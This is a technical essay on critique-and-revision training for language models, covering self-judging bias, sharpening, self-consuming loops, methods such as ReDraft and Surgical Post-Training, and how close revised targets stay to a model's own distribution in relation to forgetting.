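In the original essay from one of the GPT-3.5 sequences, a student whose team has failed to turn up for practice writes, "I felt a shadow enveloping me". The first revision replaced this with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me", and the judge raised its score for detail from 5 to 8. Two rounds later the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered that score from 9 to 7. A developer can learn little about the essay from either change in score.

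Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the author share weaknesses because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because when a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to people's. The gap between the judge's scores and people's was also clear only when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, although 23 essays may be too few to detect a small one.

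These results suggest that a developer should have a different judge do the final scoring, or at least a fresh copy of the model. They also suggest not giving the reviser a long history. Madaan and colleagues kept all earlier drafts and comments in the prompt so that the model would not repeat its mistakes. Liu and colleagues varied this history when DeepSeek-V3 revised travel plans, and got the best trade-off between cost and accuracy when they showed the model only its latest attempt and the feedback on that attempt.

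### The gap between judging and generating

If developers train on revisions and then start again with the trained model, the drafts improve, but the model also needs to recognise answers that are better than its new drafts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each of them once. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the answers that passed with the accuracy of all its answers:

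gap = accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers.

Qwen-1.5 7B answered 53.2% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Accuracy was about 4 points higher among the answers it accepted after writing a short justification. Fine-tuning on the accepted answers should therefore raise accuracy by about 4 points, minus whatever the model fails to learn from them.

The gap between a model's accuracy before and after filtering its answers by its own judgement depends on both the model and the task. The smallest models had almost no gap in mathematics. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, most models still had no gap,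 but filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%.

Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle of generating, judging and training with four Qwen-1.5 models. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and about as fast for the 72-billion-parameter model as for the 7-billion one. This took four rounds on harder mathematics problems. Part of the early improvement in accuracy came from the two smaller models learning to present their answers in the required format, rather than from judging.

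The models also lost variety. After each round of training, they were more likely to find a correct answer within a few attempts at a question, but less likely to find one within many attempts. They had become more reliable on questions they could already answer, but had stopped producing some of their rare correct answers. This is a serious problem for a developer looking for improbable targets, because those rare answers are the valuable ones.

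The researchers traced the loss to errors in judging. The loss did not occur when they filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers with the true labels. Using the stronger 72-billion-parameter model as the judge did not prevent it, because that model also accepted some wrong answers, and the smaller model then concentrated on them.

In these experiments the models only selected among finished answers, whereas a reviser can write an answer that was not in the sample. But a reviser also has to recognise what is wrong, and the trivia result suggests that it can't when it lacks the relevant fact. The clock-reading model had the same difficulty when nobody told it the correct time.

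### Sharpening

Training a model on its own judgements can't add information that the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the model's improvement as sharpening, which means moving probability towards the answers that the model rates highest. The rating can be the model's verdict on an answer or the probability it assigns to the whole answer.

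Repeated revision can help because a model may give an answer a high probability and still fail to write it. For example, a model might begin 60% of its answers with the word A and then choose equally among five continuations, so each of these answers has a probability of 12%. It begins the other 40% with B and follows B with one particular continuation 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Software that picks the most likely word at each step starts with A and misses the most likely answer.

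Huang and colleagues also analyse reinforcement learning with the log-probability of the answer as the reward. Ideally, this training makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β, where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. With β = 1, this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. For three answers, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% then become 78%, 20% and 2%. Repeating the procedure with the new model's probabilities changes them to 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%.

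The order of the answers never changes. Two rounds make the model much more reliable if the first answer is correct, but they nearly eliminate the correct answer if it is third. This is one way a model can lose rare correct answers, as the models in Song and colleagues' experiments did.

Sharpening can also take many samples. If a model produces its highest-rated answer with probability p, finding that answer takes about 1/p samples, and Huang and colleagues prove that methods that only sample and score answers can't do better in general. They also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can need fewer samples when the set of possible models has a suitable structure, and exponentially fewer in a simple linear case. But exploration still searches for the answer that the model rates highest, so it reduces the sampling needed without improving the standard used to rate answers.

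In a practical test, researchers drew 50 answers per prompt, kept the most probable one and fine-tuned on it. This raised the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini by 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics and by 2% on school mathematics, compared with always picking the original model's most likely next token. Choosing the most probable answer without training on it sometimes made results worse. Short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so the selection could favour answers that skipped the reasoning.

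A written principle or hint in the prompt changes how a model rates answers, so the model may prefer an answer it would otherwise rate poorly. Training on that answer can then change which answers the model prefers even without the principle or hint. The first cycle of critique and revision can therefore do more than sharpen the model's existing preferences. A second cycle with the same principle mostly repeats information the first already supplied.

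### Correcting the data between rounds

Repeated training on a model's own output can also make the model worse. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) studies a "self-consuming training loop", in which each new generation of a model trains on samples from the previous one. Earlier research on image generators found that such loops destroy variety and that adding fresh real data can keep them stable.

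Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, studied what happens when something corrects the samples before each round. The model trains on the original real data together with the corrected samples, which follow the distribution

(p + γp\*) / (1 + γ).

Here p is the current model's distribution, p\* is the best distribution this type of model could learn, and γ is the strength of the correction. If γ is 0, there is no correction, and if γ is 1, half of the samples effectively come from p\*.

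They prove a bound on the distance between the model's parameters and the ideal ones, provided that training starts close enough to the ideal and doesn't use too much synthetic data. Each round multiplies the part of the bound that comes from the initial error by a factor proportional to 1/(1 + γ). If the factor is two-thirds without correction, 13% of that part remains after five rounds. With γ = 1, the factor is one-third and 0.4% remains. Stronger correction also allows up to twice as much synthetic data. Some error always remains, because the real data are limited and training is imperfect.

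The corrector in this proof has access to the ideal distribution, which no real reviser has. For their main experiment, Gillman and colleagues therefore used a physics simulator to correct a model that generates human movements from text descriptions. If a foot went through the floor, the simulator replaced the movement with the closest physically possible one.

Training ran for 50 rounds. In a test with 64 real examples and an equal number of synthetic ones, the model without correction collapsed, while the corrected model eventually did about as well as one that kept training on the real data alone. Correction therefore prevented the collapse, but adding synthetic data had no clear benefit over using only real data.

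The researchers left language for future work. For text, a program's tests can serve the same purpose as the simulator, since their results don't depend on the model's judgement. A model that revises its answers by its own judgement has no such independent standard, and the theorem gives no reason to expect its corrections to keep the loop stable.

### When another cycle reaches new answers

Repeated training can improve a model well beyond its starting ability when each cycle adds outside information, such as the known answers used in STaR's arithmetic experiments.

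REVES, from 2026, shows how repeated rounds of revision can widen the range of answers a model is likely to produce. In each cycle, Liu and colleagues make new exercises from the current model's successful revisions, leaving out the problems it solves on the first try and the ones it never solves. As the model improves, it occasionally solves problems it always failed before, so they enter the training data. A problem the model never solves adds no exercises, however many cycles the developer runs.

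Ordinary reinforcement learning on a sequence of attempts gives every attempt the same credit, including the wrong ones. REVES avoids this and scored 4 points higher than that approach on a programming benchmark. On a circle-packing problem, a 4-billion-parameter model matched the best results reported for much larger systems.

These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from renewing the exercises in each cycle. The exercises also train the model to revise and check answers, so results after several attempts may improve more than first answers do. Self-Distillation Zero aims to improve the first answer directly. A developer could replace its frozen reviser with the newly trained model and run the second phase again, with the pass/fail signal still providing outside information.

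No program can supply that signal for tone or moral judgement, but new comments from people, or new principles aimed at the remaining faults as in ITERALIGN, can change the training targets in each cycle. If the model, the principles and the judge all stay the same, further cycles will mostly polish the wording and make the answers the model already tends to give more common. To check whether a cycle helped, developers can have people rate samples from every cycle without telling them which cycle each came from.

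## How far revised targets lie from the model's own distribution

Developers use revision to get answers that a model rarely writes, but they often want those answers to resemble the model's own writing. One reason is that further training on unfamiliar text tends to make a model lose more of its earlier abilities, which is called forgetting. A revision can meet both aims because it can share most of its words with a draft the model has just written and still be an answer the model almost never gives.

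### Measures of distance

Edit distance compares the revision with the draft. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, use a version based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order:

change ratio = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the revision).

If a revision has 100 tokens and 80 of them also appear in the draft in that order, the ratio is 0.2. Computing it takes little compute because it needs no model. But it measures distance from one draft, not from everything the model might write. Changing a few digits in a clock reading is a tiny edit, yet it can turn a typical answer into one that a small model gives about once in 3,000 attempts, while a complete rephrasing can be just as probable as the draft. This version also ignores deletions, so the ratio is 0 if the reviser only cuts sentences.

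Perplexity measures how unlikely the revision is under the frozen base model (the model before training), given only the prompt. Because it is an average per token, it doesn't show which tokens are unlikely. Suppose a model's own answers have a perplexity of 1.30. If ten tokens in a 200-token revision have a probability of 1% each and the other 190 are as predictable as those in the model's own answers, the perplexity rises only to 1.62. In a clock reading, those ten tokens may include the digits of the time, which are what the model has to learn.

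The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities rather than their average, so a long answer doesn't dilute the effect of ten unlikely tokens. But every extra token lowers the sum, so a long, ordinary answer can score lower than a short, strange one.

KL divergence compares two distributions rather than two texts. For targets with distribution q and a model with distribution p, it is

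KL(q ‖ p) = average of log [q(y) / p(y)] over targets y drawn from q.

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Perplexity does not determine it, because

average of −log p(y) = entropy of the targets + KL(q ‖ p).

If two sets of targets have the same average log-probability under the model, the more varied set has the lower divergence from the model's distribution. Calculating this divergence for revised answers requires ρ, which involves a sum over all possible drafts.

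None of these measures shows whether an answer is correct. A model's own wrong answers usually have the lowest perplexity of all.

### What the draft and critique contribute

When a model revises its own answer, the draft and critique are in its input. After training, it has to give the same answer from the prompt alone. The ratio between the two probabilities is

w(y) = P(y | prompt, draft, critique) / P(y | prompt),

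with both probabilities taken from the model before training. If a revision has a probability of one in ten with the draft and critique in view and one in a million without them, w is 100,000. Its logarithm, about 17 bits, measures how much the added context contributed to that answer.

Copying accounts for part of this contribution. Suppose the reviser always returns the draft word for word. Each revision is then certain given its draft, but may have a probability of only 10⁻²³ given the prompt alone, so w, the ratio of the two probabilities, is 10²³. The targets still follow exactly the same distribution as the model's unaided answers. The average of log w over many drafts and revisions is the sum of two quantities: the divergence KL(ρ ‖ π) between revised and unaided answers, and the information that a revision carries about its particular draft and critique. A reviser that edits lightly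 can make the second quantity large while hardly changing the distribution of targets.

Zhang and colleagues use the same ratio to analyse OPSD, a self-distillation method in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has an expert's answer in its prompt. That answer is the added context in the ratio. They point out that the ratio can be high for a wrong answer, because it doesn't measure correctness. The context can also change the style more than the content. OPSD's developers reported that stylistic tokens contributed 6 to 15 times as much divergence as mathematical ones.

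### ReDraft

Zhang and colleagues measured how close the revisions from their method, ReDraft, were to the model's own distribution before training on them. They wanted to teach two small vision-language models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, to count objects in a photograph, put the four shuffled quarters of a photograph back in order, and read an analogue clock. GPT-5.5 wrote an expert answer for every training question. There were 2,000 questions for counting and 10,000 for each of the other two tasks.

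The model answers each question once. If the verifier finds the final answer correct, the whole response becomes a target unchanged. If not, the same model gets the image and question again, along with its failed response, GPT-5.5's response and the correct final answer. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to change as little as possible and not to borrow GPT-5.5's wording. They discard any revision whose final answer fails the verifier's check, then fine-tune the model to produce the remaining responses from the image and question alone.

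A lightly edited target stays close to the model's own text partly because it keeps the model's mistakes. In one clock example, the draft gives the time as 06:08:30. The revision keeps the draft's headings and sentence patterns, changes the hand positions and ends with the correct time, 03:30:38. But it also keeps a confused step from the draft, which puts the hour hand "at 3 and 30 seconds" in the revision. It also places the minute hand halfway between 6 and 7, when it should be just past the 6. The verifier accepts the revision because it checks only the final time.

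The researchers computed the perplexity of three answers to each of 400 questions per task, using the model before training. The table gives the medians over all three tasks.

| Answer | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own failed answer | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Its verified revision | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.5's answer | 5.33 | 5.90 |

By this measure the revisions were much closer to the failed answers than to GPT-5.5's. The tasks differed a good deal, however.

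| Task and model | First answers correct | Failed answers repaired | Perplexity of failed answers | Perplexity of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 3B | 65.9% | 76.6% | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| Clock reading, 3B | 0.03% | 56.8% | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| Jigsaw, 3B | 0.2% | 92.3% | 1.28 | 4.00 |
| Counting, 7B | 77.4% | 98.2% | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| Clock reading, 7B | 0.7% | 65.0% | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Jigsaw, 7B | 6.1% | 94.0% | 2.06 | 2.75 |

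The 3B model's jigsaw revisions had a median perplexity of 4.00, so they were far from its usual answers. The instructions for this task probably explain part of the difference, because they ask for a separate step with visual evidence for each of the four positions, whether or not the draft had such steps. In the published example, the revision keeps almost nothing of the draft except the start of the last sentence, so asking for a light edit does not guarantee one.

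### Why a close revision can still be out of reach

If each answer is 200 tokens long, its probability is its perplexity raised to the power −200. For the 3B model, the overall median perplexities then correspond to probabilities of about 10⁻²³ for a failed answer, 10⁻⁴² for a revision and 10⁻¹⁴⁵ for GPT-5.5's answer. The revision's perplexity is only a quarter higher than the failed answer's, but the whole revision is about 10¹⁹ times less probable, and no practical number of samples would produce it.

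The failed answer, which the model did write, is also improbable, because any long answer can be worded in so many ways. Each of the model's failed clock readings is extremely unlikely, but together they make up 99.97% of its output. So a probability of 10⁻⁴² for one revision does not show that sampling would fail to find a good answer. Whether it would depends on Z, the combined probability of all acceptable answers.

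Perplexity is a poor guide to Z. In the 3B results, the counting revisions had a higher perplexity than the clock revisions (1.59 against 1.44), even though the model counted correctly on 66% of first attempts and read the clock correctly on only 0.03%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the counting revisions come only from questions the model had failed, but the two perplexities still don't reflect the large difference in skill.

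Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, show how Z enters the divergence. Let p be the model's distribution and let p_C be the same distribution restricted to acceptable answers and rescaled to sum to one. If every target is acceptable, then

KL(targets ‖ p) = KL(targets ‖ p_C) + log(1/Z).

For an acceptable answer, p(y) = Z × p_C(y), so replacing p with p_C inside the logarithm leaves a constant, log(1/Z). No choice of acceptable targets can make the divergence smaller than this constant. The other term measures how unusual the targets are compared with the acceptable answers the model would favour. It is zero if the targets follow p_C, as they would if a developer sampled from the model and discarded the failures.

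For the 3B clock task, log(1/Z) is about 12 bits. At 200 tokens, −log p(y) averages about 105 bits for a revision and 82 bits for a failed answer, and the latter is approximately the entropy of the model's own answers. If the revisions are as varied as the failed answers, the total divergence is therefore roughly 23 bits, at least half of which is unavoidable. The same estimate for GPT-5.5's clock readings is more than 300 bits, nearly all of which comes from how GPT-5.5 writes rather than from what the small model gets wrong.

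These figures depend on the assumed length and on how varied the revisions are. If the reviser always uses the same few phrases, the targets have lower entropy and the divergence is higher.

### What training on the closer targets achieved

ReDraft raised accuracy on the new task by 56.9 points, averaged over the three tasks and two models, compared with 52.9 for ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5.5's answers. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks of older abilities, such as reading charts and documents, fell by 1.5 points with ReDraft and by 16.6 with ordinary fine-tuning.

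One run accounts for much of the difference in forgetting. When the 7B model trained on GPT-5.5's counting answers, its score on the older benchmarks fell by 61.9 points. Without that run, the average losses are 7.6 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6 for ReDraft, so the ratio falls from about 11 to below 5. But the collapse recurred in two further experiments, where the 7B model lost most of its earlier ability after training on all three tasks, either mixed together or one after another. ReDraft caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning in every run.

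The advantage in new skills is less certain, because some of the extra four points may come from longer training. ReDraft took an average of 367 updates, compared with 240. For the jigsaw, it took almost twice as many.

The other methods taught the models much less. GRPO improved accuracy only on the jigsaw with the 7B model, where 6% of first answers were already correct. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, which the researchers tried only for counting, added about one point, compared with 11 to 13 for ReDraft. OPSD gained 19.3 points and lost 6.2, and training it for 70% longer raised the gain to only 23.4. In two examples that Zhang and colleagues examined token by token, OPSD's training signal fell mostly on incidental wording, with little on the digits that decided the answer.

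Across ReDraft's runs, perplexity did not predict forgetting. Training on the 3B jigsaw revisions, which had a perplexity of 4.00, lowered the model's score on the older benchmarks by 1.1 points, while training on the 7B clock revisions, which had a perplexity of 1.41, lowered it by 4.8. Six runs on different tasks and models are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show that training on low-perplexity revisions can still cause forgetting.

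The size of the weight changes does not explain the results either. On average, ReDraft changed the model's weights 14% less than ordinary fine-tuning did, a small difference compared with the difference in forgetting. OPSD changed them least, yet it caused more forgetting than ReDraft. The direction of the changes was more informative about learning. ReDraft's changes were closer in direction to ordinary fine-tuning's than OPSD's were, especially in the part of the model that represents its vocabulary.

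### When the model cannot write the revision

Zhang and colleagues also tried withholding the correct answer. They gave the reviser only GPT-5.5's full response and asked it to repair the mistakes. The table shows the share of failed answers that each model repaired.

| Model size | Clock reading | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 7B | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| 32B | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The 3B model usually returned its original reading of the clock. Larger models were better at correcting a text by comparing it with another, but hardly better at the task itself. Even the 72B model's first answer was correct for only 0.9% of clocks and 13.5% of jigsaws.

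The experiment also made the instruction much shorter and left out most of the detailed rules, which may explain some of the small models' failure. GPT-5.5's response still ended with the correct answer, so the reviser only had to notice it and carry it over. The threshold would presumably be higher for a reviser with no reference at all.

If the starting model can't revise its answers, a stronger model can. The researchers had GPT-5.5 edit the 3B model's failed clock and jigsaw answers, changing only what was wrong. The edits had a median perplexity of 3.29, compared with 8.16 for GPT-5.5's own answers and 1.75 for the failed ones. The failed answers' perplexity is higher here than in the earlier measurements of the same two tasks, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

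An outside editor therefore brings the targets much of the way to the model's own distribution, but the passages it changes are still in its own wording. At a perplexity of 3.29, a 200-token text has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰³. Training on the edits gave higher accuracy than training on GPT-5.5's own answers, with 85.8% instead of 76.4% on clocks and 79.3% instead of 72.5% on jigsaws. The edits had a smaller advantage in preserving older abilities. Training on clocks lowered performance on these by about 3.0 points with the edits, 3.7 with GPT-5.5's answers and 0.8 with the model's own revisions.

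### Surgical Post-Training

Lin and Han also use an outside editor, and limit how much it may change. Qwen3-8B answers mathematics problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrects the wrong answers while imitating their style. Lin and Han discard corrections with a wrong final answer, and then those with a change ratio above 0.6.

This limit was chosen because it takes less compute than perplexity. A test of whether it selects similar texts found a mean perplexity under Qwen3-8B of 1.60 in a sample of 1,000 corrections below the limit and 1.95 in 1,000 above it. Corrections above the limit were thus less predictable on average, but the difference is small. Even the heavily edited answers were fairly predictable, perhaps because Gemini was instructed to match the style.

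A tighter limit leaves fewer usable pairs. A limit of 0.5 left 1,998 pairs from 6,171 failed answers, and a limit of 0.7 left 3,646. With equal numbers of training pairs, filtering at 0.6 gave an average score of 53.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 51.9% for unfiltered corrections.

The next table shows how Qwen3-8B scored after training on different targets. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, an ability that the mathematics data did not cover.

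| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on Gemini's own answers | 41.0% | 79.6% |
| Fine-tuning on Gemini's corrections | 50.5% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning on Qwen's own correct answers | 47.3% | 81.5% |
| Lin and Han's method on the corrections | 52.1% | 84.8% |

Fine-tuning Qwen on Gemini's own solutions made it worse at mathematics, while fine-tuning it on Gemini's corrections of Qwen's solutions made it better. Using targets closer to Qwen's own distribution did less to reduce forgetting. Qwen's IFEval score still fell by 3.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections, compared with 3.4 for Gemini's own answers. The benefit was clearer with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose score fell by 11.5 points with Gemini's answers, 5.0 with Gemini's corrections and 2.4 with Llama's own correct answers.

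Lin and Han conclude that nearby targets are necessary but not sufficient, and they change the loss as well. They define a reward that grows as the target becomes more probable than it was before training:

r(y) = β log [P_now(y | prompt) / P_start(y | prompt)], with β = 0.1.

The loss for a target is −log σ(r), where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). The strength of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(r), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the target becomes more probable. It falls below 0.05 once the target is about 10¹³ times more probable than at the start. A 200-token revision with a perplexity of 1.62 starts at a probability of about 10⁻⁴², so the updates become weak long before the model is certain to write it. Ordinary fine-tuning has no factor that weakens the updates in this way. The full method adds a second term that makes the failed draft less probable, because the two texts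 share so many words that raising the probability of one tends to raise that of the other.

The loss may not account for all of the difference. Lin and Han tuned each method separately and used a learning rate five times higher for ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen than for their own method, and a higher learning rate can cause more forgetting.

ReDraft used ordinary fine-tuning and lost little performance. Its reviser was the model being trained rather than an outside one, but the two studies also used different tasks, models and benchmarks, so they don't settle how much keeping targets close to the model's own distribution can achieve without changing the loss function.

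### Moving an expert's answer towards the model

ReDraft and Surgical Post-Training revise the model's own incorrect answer towards a correct one, whereas Karan and colleagues rewrite an expert's answer until the model assigns it a higher probability.

The model writes the new version block by block, with the expert's answer in its input. After each block, the software tries ten times to improve the text so far. It cuts the text at a random point and has the model write a new continuation, still with the expert's answer in view. Then it decides whether to keep the new continuation or the old one. Under the standard Metropolis–Hastings rule, it would accept the new one with probability

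min(1, w(old) / w(new)),

where w is the ratio defined earlier, now with the expert's answer as the context. The rule therefore favours continuations that owe less to the expert. Karan and colleagues prove that repeating such steps never increases the divergence from the model and eventually produces answers distributed as p_C.

To save computation, they used a simpler rule in practice and accepted any continuation that made the text more probable given the question alone. This rule moves towards the most probable acceptable answers instead of sampling acceptable answers in proportion to their probability, so it probably makes the targets less varied, and the proof no longer applies. The measured divergence still fell steadily as the number of steps rose from zero to ten, and accuracy after training tended to rise.

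The table compares fine-tuning on the expert answers, on the model's single rewrite of them, and on the versions after repeated sampling. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task and, in brackets, the average on older abilities.

| Task | Before training | Expert answers | Single rewrite | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.3% (59.7%) | 61.8% (52.0%) | 61.3% (55.8%) | 66.0% (58.6%) |
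| Mathematics | 31.5% (42.2%) | 24.3% (38.9%) | not tested | 49.5% (42.0%) |
| Medical questions | 35.3% (59.7%) | 44.8% (35.3%) | 45.7% (51.2%) | 45.8% (51.6%) |

The chemistry and medical results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the mathematics results are for Qwen2.5-3B. After training, another 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, could solve some chemistry problems that it had never solved in many attempts before training. So targets near a model's own distribution can still teach it something new.

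Revised targets have to be close to the distribution of the model being trained. Qwen reached 57.3% accuracy when trained on chemistry answers that Olmo had rewritten, compared with 61.8% when trained on the original expert answers.

Repeated sampling requires generating well over 100,000 tokens for an answer at the maximum length of 1,856 tokens, whereas a revision requires generating one extra answer. On the medical questions, the only open-ended task of the three, repeated sampling was barely better than the single rewrite.

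Rewriting can also replace a true statement with a false one. In one chemistry example, the expert's answer correctly describes oxane as a six-membered ring. The rewritten version calls it a five-membered ring, although the molar weight at the end is still correct. About 5% of the rewritten answers no longer contained the correct result, and the procedure had no verifier to remove them. The search favors text that is likely under the model, which may include some of the model's misconceptions.

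### Answers about values and safety

A program can check the answers to nearly all of these tasks. Even for the medical questions, a grading model compared each answer with a reference. When a prompt concerns values, people may disagree about which answers are acceptable, so Z and the minimum divergence depend on who judges the answers.

For simple cases, the rate of harmless answers gives a rough estimate of the minimum divergence. When Delage and colleagues reran the 2022 Constitutional AI procedure, GPT-5 judged 19% of Mistral 7B's first drafts harmless. The minimum at that rate is about 2.4 bits, compared with 12 for the clocks. But a demanding judge could accept a much smaller share of drafts when the model has to reply tactfully to someone who is grieving or describe a moral dispute fairly.

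The closest likelihood measurements concern safety answers that a model wrote without revising a draft. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models on safety answers that they generate themselves. On Qwen3-1.7B, these answers had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of safety examples from a stronger teacher. The gap resembles the one between ReDraft's revisions and GPT-5.5's answers, which suggests that self-written text stays close to the model's own distribution on safety too. This may not carry over to Constitutional AI, where one model wrote the revisions and a different one was trained on them.

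*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures divergence instead of perplexity. It takes 500 harmful answers sampled from Qwen3-0.6B and, at every token, compares the trained model's probabilities with those of a teacher that has a safety instruction in its prompt. The same comparison would work for critique and revision. A developer could put the principle, the draft and the critique in the teacher's prompt and see which tokens this added context makes more or less likely.

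Lowering the perplexity of targets may not help much beyond a certain point. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) examined how well models keep safe behaviour when developers later fine-tune them on ordinary data. The perplexity of the safety targets correlated only weakly (0.28) with how much of the behaviour survived. The relationship was strongest at moderate to high perplexities, where rigid refusals lie. Below a perplexity of about 3, lowering it further brought little benefit. The variety, length and safety of the answers also mattered.

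## What training on revised targets changes

The last step of critique and revision is to train the starting model to give the revised answer to the prompt without the help the reviser had.

For a prompt x and a revision y of T tokens, the loss is

L(y) = −log π(y | x) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T,

where π is now the model in training. As with any targets, the average loss is their entropy plus KL(ρ ‖ π), where ρ is the distribution of revised answers. Training can't change the entropy, so the loss is lowest when π equals ρ. A model that learned perfectly would give revised answers on its first attempt, in the same proportions as the reviser.

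### Why distant targets cause large updates

The loss acts on the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If the target token has probability p, the loss raises its score by an amount proportional to 1 − p and lowers the other tokens' scores by the same total. The factor 1 − p is 0.05 for a target token with probability 0.95 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01.

Suppose a 200-token revision contains ten corrected tokens with a probability of 1% each and 190 others at 95%. The pushes add up to 19.4, and about half of that comes from the ten corrections. An outside expert's answer of the same length might have 100 tokens at 95% and 100 at 20%, because the expert phrases things differently. Its pushes add up to 85, more than four times as much, and most of that trains the model to copy the expert's wording. These sums are only a rough guide, because pushes from different tokens can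 partly cancel.

The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so a large update for one kind of text can change the others. According to *TMS* (2026), this problem can grow during training because a model learning a task often shifts probability to correct answers worded differently from the single reference answer. The reference then becomes less probable, so the loss produces large updates toward the reference's exact wording, which can disturb unrelated abilities. Training on fixed references also limits variety. In one comparison in *TMS*, fine-tuning raised first-attempt accuracy from 48.1% to 62.4%, about as much as GRPO did, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts rose only from 62.0% to 66.0%, compared with 73.9% for GRPO.

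Some improbable tokens may cause more forgetting than others. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting mainly to "confident conflicts", which are target tokens that the model gives low probability while giving nearly all the probability to a different token. Reducing the weight of these tokens in the loss reduced forgetting significantly. *InfoSFT* (2026) argues for a similar rule that gives the most weight to tokens of medium probability. Both methods suit revised targets poorly, because the correction itself is often a confident conflict. For example, if a model assigns high probability to the wrong time when reading a clock, these methods would give less weight to the digits of the right time.

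Keeping the draft's wording also keeps the training text close to what the model writes itself. Fine-tuning trains a model to continue text from the training data, but in use the model continues its own text. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that fine-tuning is efficient when the two are similar, and that otherwise it may change how the model behaves after text it rarely writes. A light revision matches the draft up to the first correction, so the model learns to make that correction at a point where it would otherwise have gone wrong.

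### Forgetting and on-policy data

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, and two research groups showed in 2025 that this is largely because the model trains on its own current answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

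To find out why, they turned to a small image classifier that they could train many times. The network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing, and then trained on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different sets of labels were equally right. How much the network forgot about clothing depended on

KL(model before training ‖ model after training), measured on the digits.

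The divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would require the smallest divergence. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on well-chosen targets therefore doesn't have to cause much forgetting, which supports the case for revising a model's own drafts.

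However, a model can't learn an improbable answer without some divergence. If it fails a share a of the questions before training and a share b afterwards, the divergence is at least

a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Reducing failures from 50% to 10% requires at least 0.7 bits of divergence, and reducing them from 99.97% to 10% requires at least 3.3 bits. It is unclear how much forgetting this causes, because the relation between the two may differ from task to task. ReDraft taught a small model to read clocks, which it had almost always failed to do, and the model's scores on older benchmarks fell by less than a point.

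In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each table cell gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on the trained skill, followed by the average change on other tests.

| Trained skill | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
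| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Countdown puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

They also fine-tuned models on their own correct answers, sampled once before training began. These models still forgot much more than models trained with GRPO did for a similar gain. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models didn't reach the same accuracy. Sampling new answers at the start of every pass through the prompts instead matched or exceeded the accuracy of fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting.

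Revisions made once, before training, have the same weakness as the single batch of correct answers. They may be close to what the starting model would write, but they stay fixed while the model changes during training. A developer can address this by having the partly trained model draft and revise again, as ITERALIGN does to find the remaining faults.

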